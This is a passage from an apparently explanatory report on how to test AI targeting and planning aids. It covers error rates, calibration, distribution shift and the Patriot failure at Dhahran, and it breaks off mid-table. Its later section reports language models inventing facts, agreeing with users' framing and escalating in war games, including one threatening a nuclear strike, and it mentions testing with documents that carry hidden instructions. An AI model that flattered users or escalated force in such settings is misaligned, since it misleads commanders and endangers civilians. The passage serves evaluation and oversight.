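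Missed objects are also harder to count once the system is in use. Reviewers look at flags, so they may notice the false ones, but nobody looks at the 865 sites without a flag. To estimate the misses, staff would have to check a random sample of those sites. In the example, 100 checks would find about one missed object.

### Precision where targets are rare

The detection rate and the false flag rate describe the system, but precision also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of objects in the area that are military. In the table, only the base rate changes.

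| Military objects per 1,000 sites | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 50 | 2% |

If a developer tests software on a collection of pictures that is half military, it might have a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of the sites it flags are military. In a province where only one site in 100 is military, the same software will be wrong about five flags in six. An assessor should therefore ask for the detection rate and false flag rate and work out the precision for the area where the system will run. The share of military sites in that area is also an estimate, so it makes sense to try several values.

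The same arithmetic explains why Patriot's two figures differed so much. SpaceNews reported that coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of major combat, while Iraq launched nine tactical ballistic missiles. At that ratio, mistaken engagements can make up a large share of the total even if the error rate per sortie is tiny.

A high base rate has the opposite effect. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an argument that people put to Manson, a journalist who has written a history of Project Maven. They argued that in a Pacific war, civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared area, so nearly everything still there would be hostile and a weaker algorithm might be good enough. If 900 of 1,000 vessels were military, the system in the example would reach a precision above 99%. But this depends on the civilians having left. Each of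 the other 100 vessels would still have a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the high precision would give an analyst less reason to check each flag.

Surprise attacks are extremely rare, so most of a warning system's alarms can be false even if it seldom makes mistakes. In an invented example, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 10 million days there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of its 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. An officer who knows only that the system "is wrong once in 10,000 days" might easily conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real.

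The result depends heavily on the prior chance of attack, which nobody can measure. If a crisis raises it to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. That figure would be lower if the false alarm rate also rose, as it may in a crisis, when both sides move forces and jam each other's sensors. If a second system had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, an alarm from both would be about 99.9% likely to be real, even at the original prior. If both systems read the same faulty sensor, the second alarm would add almost no evidence.

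### How many tests a claim needs

A test result is an estimate, and a small test gives a loose one. If testers show the system 20 launchers and it flags 18, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 68% to 99%. With 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%. (These are 95% confidence intervals, ranges calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time.)

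For a claim of high reliability, the simplest plan is a test in which the system may not fail at all. If its true reliability is R, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers choose n so that a system no better than R would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

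where ln is the natural logarithm. The result has to be rounded up. At 95% confidence, a claim of 90% reliability needs 29 successes without a failure, 99% needs 299 and 99.9% needs 2,995. Each additional nine therefore multiplies the work by about ten. A plan that tolerates one failure costs more, and for the 99% claim the number of cases rises from 299 to 473.

Solving the formula for the error rate gives the "rule of three". If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

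The 95% figure means that a system with a true reliability of 99% or less would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the claim. If a supplier submits 20 versions that all fall just short of 99%, on average one will pass by luck. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed.

Testers also need separate cases for each claim. To show that the system misses fewer than 1% of launchers, they need 299 launchers. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of schools, they need 299 schools, and another 299 clinics to show the same for clinics. Pictures of farms are plentiful, but they can't be used to test whether the system misses launchers. Launchers may be hard to find, because an opponent may own only a few dozen of a new type and hide most of them. Someone also has to establish the right answer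 for each case. If that took ten minutes per site (an illustrative figure), 2,995 cases would take about 500 hours.

### Why similar test cases count for less

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but the images in large military collections rarely are. Fifty pictures of one airfield, taken on one satellite pass, show the same aircraft in the same light and haze. If the model mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher in one picture, it will probably do so in many of the others.

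Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, equal to 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the within-group correlation. The correlation ranges from 0, when results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, to 1, when all results in a group are the same. In an invented example, 1,000 images fall into 20 groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the images provide as much information as about 1,000/5.9, or 169, independent images. If the system made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate under the rule of three would be about 1.8% instead of 0.3%.

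Taking more pictures of the same 20 places hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would never give more information than 200 independent images. If the testers spread the original 1,000 pictures over 200 places, with five of each, they would have the equivalent of about 714 independent images. A test report should therefore give the number of places, days and sensors as well as the number of images.

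A test is also not independent if the developers have seen it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) lists accuracy, precision and recall among the measures for testing AI. It requires an independent set of test data that shares no items with the training data and that testers keep from the developers. It also warns that retraining a model on the same data may produce a different model, so an assessor cannot assume that old results apply to the retrained one. The manual does not cover generative AI, whose written answers are harder to mark as right or wrong.

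### Confidence scores and calibration

Many models attach a confidence score to each label. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the model is right. To check it, testers group labels with similar scores and count how many are correct.

Suppose a model gives 200 flags a confidence of 90% each, and 150 are correct (invented figures). A well-calibrated model would get about 180 right, so this one, at 75%, is overconfident. The shortfall of 30 is about seven times the typical chance variation, so chance is not a believable explanation. If 15 of only 20 flags were correct, the rate would still be 75%, but the evidence of overconfidence would be weaker, because a well-calibrated model would do that badly about 4% of the time.

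An Air Force experiment in 2021 found a much wider gap between a target recognition program's own scores and its actual accuracy. Developers had trained the program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's estimate that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its own scores indicated 90%. The article doesn't give the number of test images, so the 25% is a rough figure, but a small sample is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Simpson blamed the training data. Users could not tell from the scores that the program was working outside the conditions it had been trained on.

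If testers find that the model is consistently overconfident, they can correct for it, for instance by displaying 75% wherever the model reports 90%. The correction is reliable only while conditions stay the same. It can fail if the base rate (the share of sites that are military) changes, even if the model and the image quality do not. For example, if a score of 90% is accurate where one site in ten is military, the true probability at that score is only about 45% where one site in 100 is military.

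Calibration alone does not make a model useful. In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 sites are military, so a program that gave every site a 10% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell a launcher from a farm. Testers need to report calibration together with the detection and false flag rates.

### What testing alone cannot establish

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a level typical of aircraft controls. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure.

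Testers would take far too long to reach the required reliability by repairing faults as they appear. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one by one, and projected the trend forward. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find.

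Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To have the same confidence in a billion hours of failure-free operation, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing. In their test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

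Image classifiers make errors so often that testers can measure a false flag rate of 5%, for example, in days. Neither paper is about image classifiers, but their argument applies to the event a commander most wants to rule out, a wrong target that passes every check. In the earlier hazard analysis, with two independent reviewers, one wrong site reached the commander about every 222 days. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 666 days without an error, with the same model, staff and kind of targets throughout. Those conditions are unlikely to stay the same for that long in a war.

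Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to run could meet their requirement after 1.32 years of testing. Targeting software is closer to the second case, and a computer can process stored images far faster than satellites supply them. But they also mention that someone must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program.

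Besides test results, engineers can consider how a system was built, how similar ones have performed and sometimes what they can prove about it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such prior evidence can support part of a reliability claim, and they calculate how much. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but there is no accepted measure of resemblance for software. Adding a long test without failures to this record raises confidence further, but they judge the improvement to be modest.

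Designers also cannot reach a very high reliability figure just by adding a second program and multiplying the two error rates. Experiments with separately written programs found some gain in reliability, but much less than if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same should hold when two vision models, or a model and an analyst, try to identify a half-hidden vehicle through haze.

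Design helps more when it makes less depend on the part that is hard to test. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend keeping the number of interacting components low so that engineers can analyse them. In a targeting system, for example, a short fixed program could block any target whose coordinates fall inside a site on the no-strike list. Engineers can inspect such a program line by line and test it at every boundary. Whether a listed hospital could reach the commander as a target would then depend on the program and the list, not on the vision model. The program would not protect a hospital missing from the list.

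Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed numerical limit to the reliability anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but there was still doubt about whether the simulation and the marking of answers could be trusted. They also gave more weight to the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults at all. That idea could suit the short blocking program, but it is of no use for a vision model, because everyone knows the model will make mistakes.

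### Published figures for military systems

The public record on fielded military image recognition consists of a few percentages, mostly from officials' remarks and news reports. The earliest for Maven date from its first deployment in December 2017. A week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports much worse results. Most early detections were wrong, and special operators in Somalia disconnected the software because they found it useless. Both accounts could be accurate. A model that correctly labels 80 of 100 vehicles, but also marks 100 rocks as vehicles, has a detection rate of 80% and a precision of 44%, meaning that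 44% of its vehicle labels are correct.

In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps' work on AI targeting, described a recent test to an online audience. The AI alone had a precision of 44%, people alone about 85%, and people shown where to look by the AI more than 95%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The time needed fell from more than 320 minutes to about an hour. This is the most informative public result, because it compares the software, the people and the two together. It suggests that software whose flags are mostly wrong can still help, if people reject the bad ones. But O'Callaghan was describing his own programme, and he gave neither the number of objects nor the share of real targets missed. If the test had 100 objects, a score of 95% would be consistent with a true rate of about 89% to 98%.

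The most quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In the version given by the Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, a summary of reporting on Maven in Ukraine, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Military Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data, but broadens them from tanks to "objects" and from snow to bad weather or poor visibility, where it puts Maven's rate below 30%. Neither version gives a false flag rate, so readers can't calculate how many of Maven's flags were wrong.

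These figures also go out of date quickly, because a retrained model may perform differently. Manson recounts that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, and that the Americans had companies retrain them overnight. None of the published percentages covers the versions used in the 2026 Iran war. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser who studies AI professionally, said in March 2026 that he was not sure exactly how the military was using it in Iran.

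The Pentagon presumably holds better data than it publishes, but secrecy may not be the only reason for the gaps. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and keeping it working, and quoted a speaker who said its testers were "not classically trained to do this". The National Academies also expect users to compare an AI system's performance with how well the work was done before the system was introduced. That requires measuring people's error rate too, on the same sites and under the same time pressure. O'Callaghan's 85% and Bloomberg's 84% are the only figures for human performance in this public record. Neither source describes how difficult the images were, and only O'Callaghan gave a time for the work without AI.

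## Conditions the tests did not cover

Error rates from a test hold only for data that resemble the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. It can change every rate in the assessment even if the software stays the same. Suppose the invented system that screens 1,000 sites a day is moved to a new province, where it flags 70% of the 100 military objects instead of 90%, and 15% of the other 900 sites instead of 5%. It now produces 70 correct flags and 135 false ones, so its precision falls from 67% to 34%, but nothing on the analyst's screen shows the change.

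### How war changes the data

Terrain and weather are the most familiar reasons that conditions in use differ from those in testing. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model trained without data from freezing weather, which will not be accurate in it. Other changes are gradual, such as dirt building up on a sensor or a landscape changing in satellite images, so staff have no reason for alarm on any single day. Even an update to a sensor's software can alter the data.

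War also damages equipment and breaks communication links. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), noise, dropouts and faulty equipment affect field data, and theory does not yet explain well how AI models behave under these conditions. If a headquarters loses its satellite link, for example, the software may keep ranking sites from yesterday's images after the launchers have moved.

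Opponents introduce new equipment and change their habits, and a system that works well can prompt changes that make its own training data obsolete. If the system helps air strikes destroy launchers parked beside roads, the surviving crews may start parking in barns, and training pictures of roadside launchers will no longer show what the system has to find.

Wartime conditions are the least represented in test data because most collection happens in peacetime, often with undamaged vehicles in the open. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a large set of radar images of vehicles, notes that earlier sets came from ideal environments. Testers cannot photograph camouflage or bomb damage that does not exist yet, and an opponent has good reason to hide its newest weapons until it needs them. Once fighting starts, the people who could label new images have little time to do so.

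### When the model recognises the background

A target-recognition system can score well on a test by using parts of the image other than the target. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. The network identified ten military vehicles in a standard public collection with 99.1% accuracy. He then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It still reached 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%, so much of the information needed for a good score was in the ground around each vehicle.

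That shortcut fails when the ground changes. On the ATRNet-STAR images, which show 40 types of civilian vehicle, Shaya's network scored 96.8% in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. Blanking out everything except the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background was causing some of the errors. The test is harsh because most of the training images came from a single type of terrain, and a network trained on a more varied set might do better. But the low score is not unique to Shaya's network, since the ATRNet-STAR paper reports between 12.9% and 33.6% for comparable networks.

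Scores also fell when the radar's viewing angle changed. Networks that scored 83–89% at the single angle they had trained on averaged 58% when the angle differed by 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training pictures over more angles did not help. Scores depended on how far the test angle was from the nearest angle in the training data. An assessor should therefore ask how far the planned use is from the closest tested condition, as well as how many conditions the supplier tested.

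### Listing the conditions and combining them

The assessor begins by listing everything that could change. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, provides the first items: new target types, different sensors and resolutions, changes in a target's pose or shape, hidden targets, noise and jamming. Local staff can add conditions they know about, such as the month when the valleys fill with fog.

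Testing each condition separately is not enough, because haze and a dirty lens may together defeat a model that copes with either. But the combinations multiply quickly. Five factors with four levels each, such as four terrains and four kinds of weather, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Pairwise coverage reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of levels appears together in at least one test. With three factors of two levels each, four tests can replace eight:

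| Test | Terrain | Weather | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Clear | Clean |
| 2 | Desert | Haze | Dirty |
| 3 | Forest | Clear | Dirty |
| 4 | Forest | Haze | Clean |

Any two columns of this table contain all four possible pairs. The larger case has ten pairs of factors with 16 combinations each, which makes 160 pairs of levels. One test covers ten of these, and a suitable arrangement covers all 160 in 16 tests. Each test is a condition and still needs enough images to measure an error rate. A 99% claim requires 299 independent cases per condition with no failures, so this arrangement needs 4,784 cases, compared with 306,176 for testing every combination.

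No test in the small table combines forest, haze and a dirty sensor, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three. In the larger case, the 16 tests cover only a quarter of the three-way combinations, and covering all of them would take at least 64 tests.

According to *TestifAI* (2026), such plans assume that most failures involve only a few interacting factors. Evidence from conventional software gives this some support. In one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value triggered about 40% of failures, two values together triggered another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90% in total. Vision models may behave differently because small image defects can add up. In *RSPDBench*, Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) applied a brightness error, blur and noise to satellite and aerial images, separately and then together. In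 25 of 40 model-dataset pairings, the combination lowered performance by over five percentage points more than the worst of the three alone.

*M³-Test* (2026) points out that coverage also depends on how testers define the factors. A plan that treats "weather" as one factor covers different combinations from a plan that separates the kind of weather from its severity. A sensible check is to run every combination once for a small part of the problem and count the failures that a shorter plan would have missed.

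Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring how far training data differ from data in the field by counting the combinations of features that occur in one dataset but not in the other. Slides from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop apply this method to a model that detects aircraft in aerial images. A model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, while one trained on 10,849 northern images worked on southern images with no loss of performance. The size of a supplier's dataset is therefore weak evidence that it covers a new region.

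### Degrading the input until the system fails

A stress test worsens one condition in steps to find where performance drops below an acceptable level. The steps matter because the decline can be sudden. When Faruk and colleagues blurred images slightly, models lost an average of 0.6% of their normal score, and a tester who stopped there would have called them robust. The average loss rose to 16.0% when each pixel covered twice the width on the ground, and to 32.8% when it covered four times the width.

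Averages hide large differences between models. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images with 12 kinds of damage at five severities. On one set of overhead scenes, motion blur reduced the best model's accuracy from 97.4% to 71.0%, and another model's from 90.9% to 32.4%. Robustness to one defect is also a poor guide to robustness to another. Cloud reduced the second model's accuracy only to 84.3%. On one of Faruk and colleagues' datasets, a buyer who tested only for coarse resolution would have chosen the model most affected by a brightness error, which a badly calibrated sensor can cause.

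Developers can prepare a model for defects they expect. When Faruk and colleagues retrained the final stage of each model on damaged images from one dataset, the average loss from severe noise fell from 15.6% to 3.7%. The loss from severely reduced resolution fell from 52.1% to 19.7%, which is still large, probably because the detail was no longer in the picture. The only remedy for that may be to wait for a sharper image. The same method applies to launchers, but the percentages do not, because these studies mostly concern land cover and types of scene.

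### Simulation and its own errors

Simulation can supply conditions that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to record, but a model trained or tested on simulated images may still fail on real ones. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, studied this problem at US Navy and Air Force laboratories with pairs of simulated and real radar images. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated images with heavy artificial noise. The copies' average accuracy was 94.4% on clean simulated images, 78.9% on real ones and 53.9% on real ones taken from a much higher angle. When the training images had no artificial noise, accuracy on real images was 11–26%.

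The 50 copies differed only in their random starting values, yet their accuracy at the higher angle ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. That comparison used 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact range means little. The spread still suggests that a retrained model may behave very differently from the old one outside familiar conditions, even if its ordinary test score barely changes.

Testers therefore have to check simulated data against real data wherever they have both. Faruk and colleagues did this for the blur they simulated. They took pictures from a satellite's 10-metre infrared band, degraded them by computer and compared them with pictures from a similar band that the satellite records at 20 metres. The median correlations were between 0.993 and 0.998. They had no such check for noise or brightness errors. Similar-looking pictures are not enough to validate a simulation for a targeting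 system, because the model may react to details that people ignore. Testers should also check that the model makes the same mistakes on the simulated and real versions of a scene, and agreement on summer scenes would not validate a simulation of winter.

### When the system declines to answer

No test plan covers everything, so designers try to make a system recognise unfamiliar inputs and abstain, returning the case to a person without a label. This is hard because models, in the National Academies' words, "do not know what they do not know". An ordinary classifier picks the closest label on its list. In one of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training pictures from the test angle and ten did not. At the widest gap in angle, the network mislabelled 89.5% of the pictures of those ten types as one of the other 30.

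Rainey and colleagues used a detector that works on the network's internal representation of each image, which is a list of numbers. It measures the distance from that list to the nearest one from the training data and flags the image as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a threshold. The designers set the threshold so that about 1% of familiar images exceed it.

The results show that abstention avoids errors but gives analysts more work. On 1,345 real images, the weakest of the four copies of the system examined closely made 417 errors. The detector marked 406 images as unfamiliar, and the copy had labelled 194 of these wrongly and 212 correctly. Returning all 406 to analysts would have avoided nearly half the errors and raised accuracy on the remaining images from 69.0% to 76.3%. But analysts would have had to review 30% of the images, more than half of which the system had labelled correctly.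 With the best copy, they would have reviewed 432 images to avoid 96 errors, or 4.5 images per error, compared with about two for the weakest copy.

In the running example, a system that abstained on 30% of its 1,000 daily sites would return 300 for a person to identify. If each took five minutes, an invented figure, that would be 25 hours of work. The workload would be heaviest when conditions change. At the higher radar angle, the detectors marked between 82% and 96% of images as unfamiliar. If nobody has time to check the returned sites, a launcher among them may be missed. A headquarters therefore needs a rule that a returned site stays "unknown" until someone identifies it.

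Detectors also make errors. All four passed an easy test, marking photographs of small household-sized objects and random noise as unfamiliar every time. But on clean simulated images, one detector marked 92% as unfamiliar, although the network had labelled most of them correctly. It is more dangerous for a detector to accept images that the network gets wrong. At the higher angle, the weakest copy's detector accepted 14 images as familiar, and the network was right about only five of them. Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar data cannot replace measuring accuracy.

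Some warnings can come from checks outside the model. Shaya suggests comparing each image's recorded radar angle with the angles in the reference library and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Software can check dates, coordinates and sensor versions in the same way. An image of a new type of launcher would still pass all these checks. Testers should also make the model fail on purpose and see whether this triggers a warning. The National Academies recommend this procedure for hidden attacks, and it would work equally well for fog.

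### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Conventional software can also fail outside its expected use. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a timing error.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count before predicting where a missile would appear next. Because the computer had limited precision, it cut off part of the result, and the error grew with the count. The error was 0.0034 seconds after one hour and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, long enough for a fast missile to travel a long way. Engineers had designed the system to operate for a few hours at one place against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about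 twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in position for days and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound.

The Army had a warning two weeks earlier. Israeli data showed that the area where the radar looked for its target had shifted by 20% after the system had run for eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the system would lose a Scud. But the Army did not use the data to calculate this limit, because officials assumed that other users were not running the system for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February, they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. By the time of the attack, the battery had run for over 100 hours, and the search area was off by about 687 metres. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took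 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

A vision model has no comparable formula for its error, so its limits are harder to find and it needs wider safety margins. The American commanders had also declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The early warning came from Israeli units that did use them.

### Limits, warnings and a practised fallback

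The crews at Dhahran needed a number, such as a maximum running time. A planner should require limits of this kind for an AI decision-support system, in terms that staff can check during an operation. The entries below are invented:

| Condition | Approved range | How staff learn of a breach | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Two coastal provinces | Software checks the coordinates | Identify sites without AI until a local test is complete |
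| Age of image | Under 48 hours | Software blocks the recommendation | Obtain a new image or postpone |
| Viewing angle | Within 5 degrees of a tested angle | Software reads the image record | Send the image to an analyst without a label |
| Model version | The version tested in March | Administrator checks at each start | Restore the tested version |
| Enemy vehicles | The 12 types in the test | Analysts report a new type | Stop using the labels for similar vehicles |

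A single successful field trial cannot establish such ranges. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that a prototype can pass a trial in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The paper proposes making a fallback part of the readiness assessment, before deployment.

The fallback needs enough people as well as a written procedure. In the Army's 2021 test, people needed more than five times as long without AI. At that ratio, a headquarters staffed for the faster pace could handle roughly a fifth as many sites by hand. If the commander still expects the usual number, staff will be tempted to skip checks. Exercises should include unannounced shutdowns, with maps, recent images and the no-strike list available offline, to measure how many sites staff identify correctly in a day. The commander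 should ask for no more targets per day than that while the system is off.

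## Language models that summarise intelligence and propose plans

A language model's summaries and plans are harder to score than a vision model's labels, because there may be no single right answer. The model builds its text piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random from the more likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. It also writes false details as fluently as true ones.

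Armed forces already want language models that help write military plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for such tools. Under the Thunderforge contract of March 2025, Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are developing software to draft operations plans and orders, initially for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

Suppose the headquarters in the running example adds a language model that reads the reports on each flagged site, summarises them in a paragraph and recommends an action. Like the rest of the example, this addition is invented.

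### How a written answer can mislead

An invention, often called a hallucination, is a statement that the source material doesn't support. For example, two reports might mention lorries arriving at a building by night, and the summary might add that the lorries carried missile canisters. The analyst can catch this only by reading the reports. Even if a model invents only 2% of its statements, about 22% of summaries with 12 statements will contain at least one invention, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.98¹²).

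Omissions are harder to notice because every sentence in the summary can be true. If one report mentions children's bicycles at the gate and the model leaves them out, the analyst has no reason to look for them. Plans can omit things too. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that software in an Air Force experiment had proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

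A model can also mention a danger and then disregard it. In one simulated nuclear crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation, but threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. A warning in a plan is therefore no evidence that the recommendation takes the danger into account.

An inconsistent model gives different recommendations for identical reports, so the night shift might read "postpone" where the day shift read "strike". Administrators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes answers more repeatable but not more correct. Small changes to the input can also alter the answer, such as writing "target" instead of "site" or loading the reports in another order. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had five models respond to a military crisis scenario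 in free text, and all five gave answers that differed in meaning between runs. For most of the models, rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more variation than random sampling did.

Models also tend to agree with the user. One likely reason is that developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. An analyst who asks the model to confirm that a building is a missile store may get a confirmation, while a colleague who asks what the building is may get a list of doubts. The confirmation looks like a second opinion but mostly reflects how the first analyst worded the question.

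A model that tends to escalate is biased towards more force than the situation calls for. Running the model many times and taking the most common answer can remove some random variation, but it will not remove a bias present in most of the runs.

### A test for written output

Experts should fix the set of scenarios before anyone sees the model's answers. For the headquarters in the example, these experts would be intelligence analysts, planners and a lawyer. Some scenarios should have a clear answer, such as a site that is plainly a school. Others should allow several acceptable plans, and some should contain too little information for any recommendation except to gather more. For each scenario, the experts list the facts a summary must include and the actions they would and would not accept. Testers use the list of facts to count omissions. Some scenarios should also include an attack,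 in the form of documents with hidden instructions.

Testers then run each prompt many times with the settings the staff will use. They change one irrelevant detail at a time, such as the order of the reports or the opinion the user expresses, and run it again. They should also change relevant details, for example by adding a report of families in the building, because a model that recommended a strike regardless of what was in the reports would pass every test that changed only irrelevant ones.

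A checker measures how often a model invents facts by splitting each summary into single factual claims and looking for the source passage that supports each one. The checker has to read the passage, since a model can cite a real report that does not contain the claim. The results should include both the share of claims that are unsupported and the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, because the second figure can be ten times the first.

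Experts grade a mix of the model's plans and plans that people wrote for the same scenarios, without knowing which are which. All the plans must be in one format, because the style would otherwise reveal the author. At least two experts should grade each plan independently. If they often disagree, a small difference in average grade between the model's plans and the human plans is only weak evidence that either set is better.

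The test report should give the worst results as well as the average. For example, a model tested on 50 scenarios could get a good average grade even if it recommended bombing a clinic in half the runs of one scenario. A commander needs to know about that scenario more than about the average. The team will also have to repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

### What 17 out of 20 shows

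In another invented test, a model reads the same six reports about one site 20 times. It recommends a strike in 17 runs and sending a drone for another look in the other three. The 95% confidence interval for the share of strike recommendations is about 62% to 97%, so 20 runs give only a rough measure of the model's consistency.

The 17 answers that favour a strike do not show that it is right, because they come from one model reading one set of reports and are not independent opinions. A misleading report can cause the same error in every run, which is a common-cause failure like the outdated database that two reviewers share. The three other answers need a close reading. If they mention a playground that the 17 leave out, they are probably right.

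An analyst at work will normally see only one answer. If the model recommends a strike 85% of the time, that answer will usually be "strike", with no sign that the model sometimes recommends something else. Asking again is a weak check, because an analyst who asks five times has a 44% chance of getting "strike" every time (0.85⁵).

The 20 runs are more useful as a baseline. Suppose the testers change only the order of the reports, and the number of runs in which the model recommends a strike falls from 17 to 9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time, so the order probably matters. A fall to 14 could easily be due to chance. If the testers instead add a reliable report that a school has opened in the building, and the model still recommends a strike in 17 runs, its failure to respond to the report is a serious fault.

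### War games for language models

Two other studies from 2024 shaped the research on escalation. Rivera and colleagues let models run imaginary countries in a conflict, and several tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to models and to national security experts. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies and in Shrivastava and colleagues' work, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the methods.

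Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' simulation to test whether models respect the laws of war. Six imaginary countries, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, all of which now have successors.

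| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
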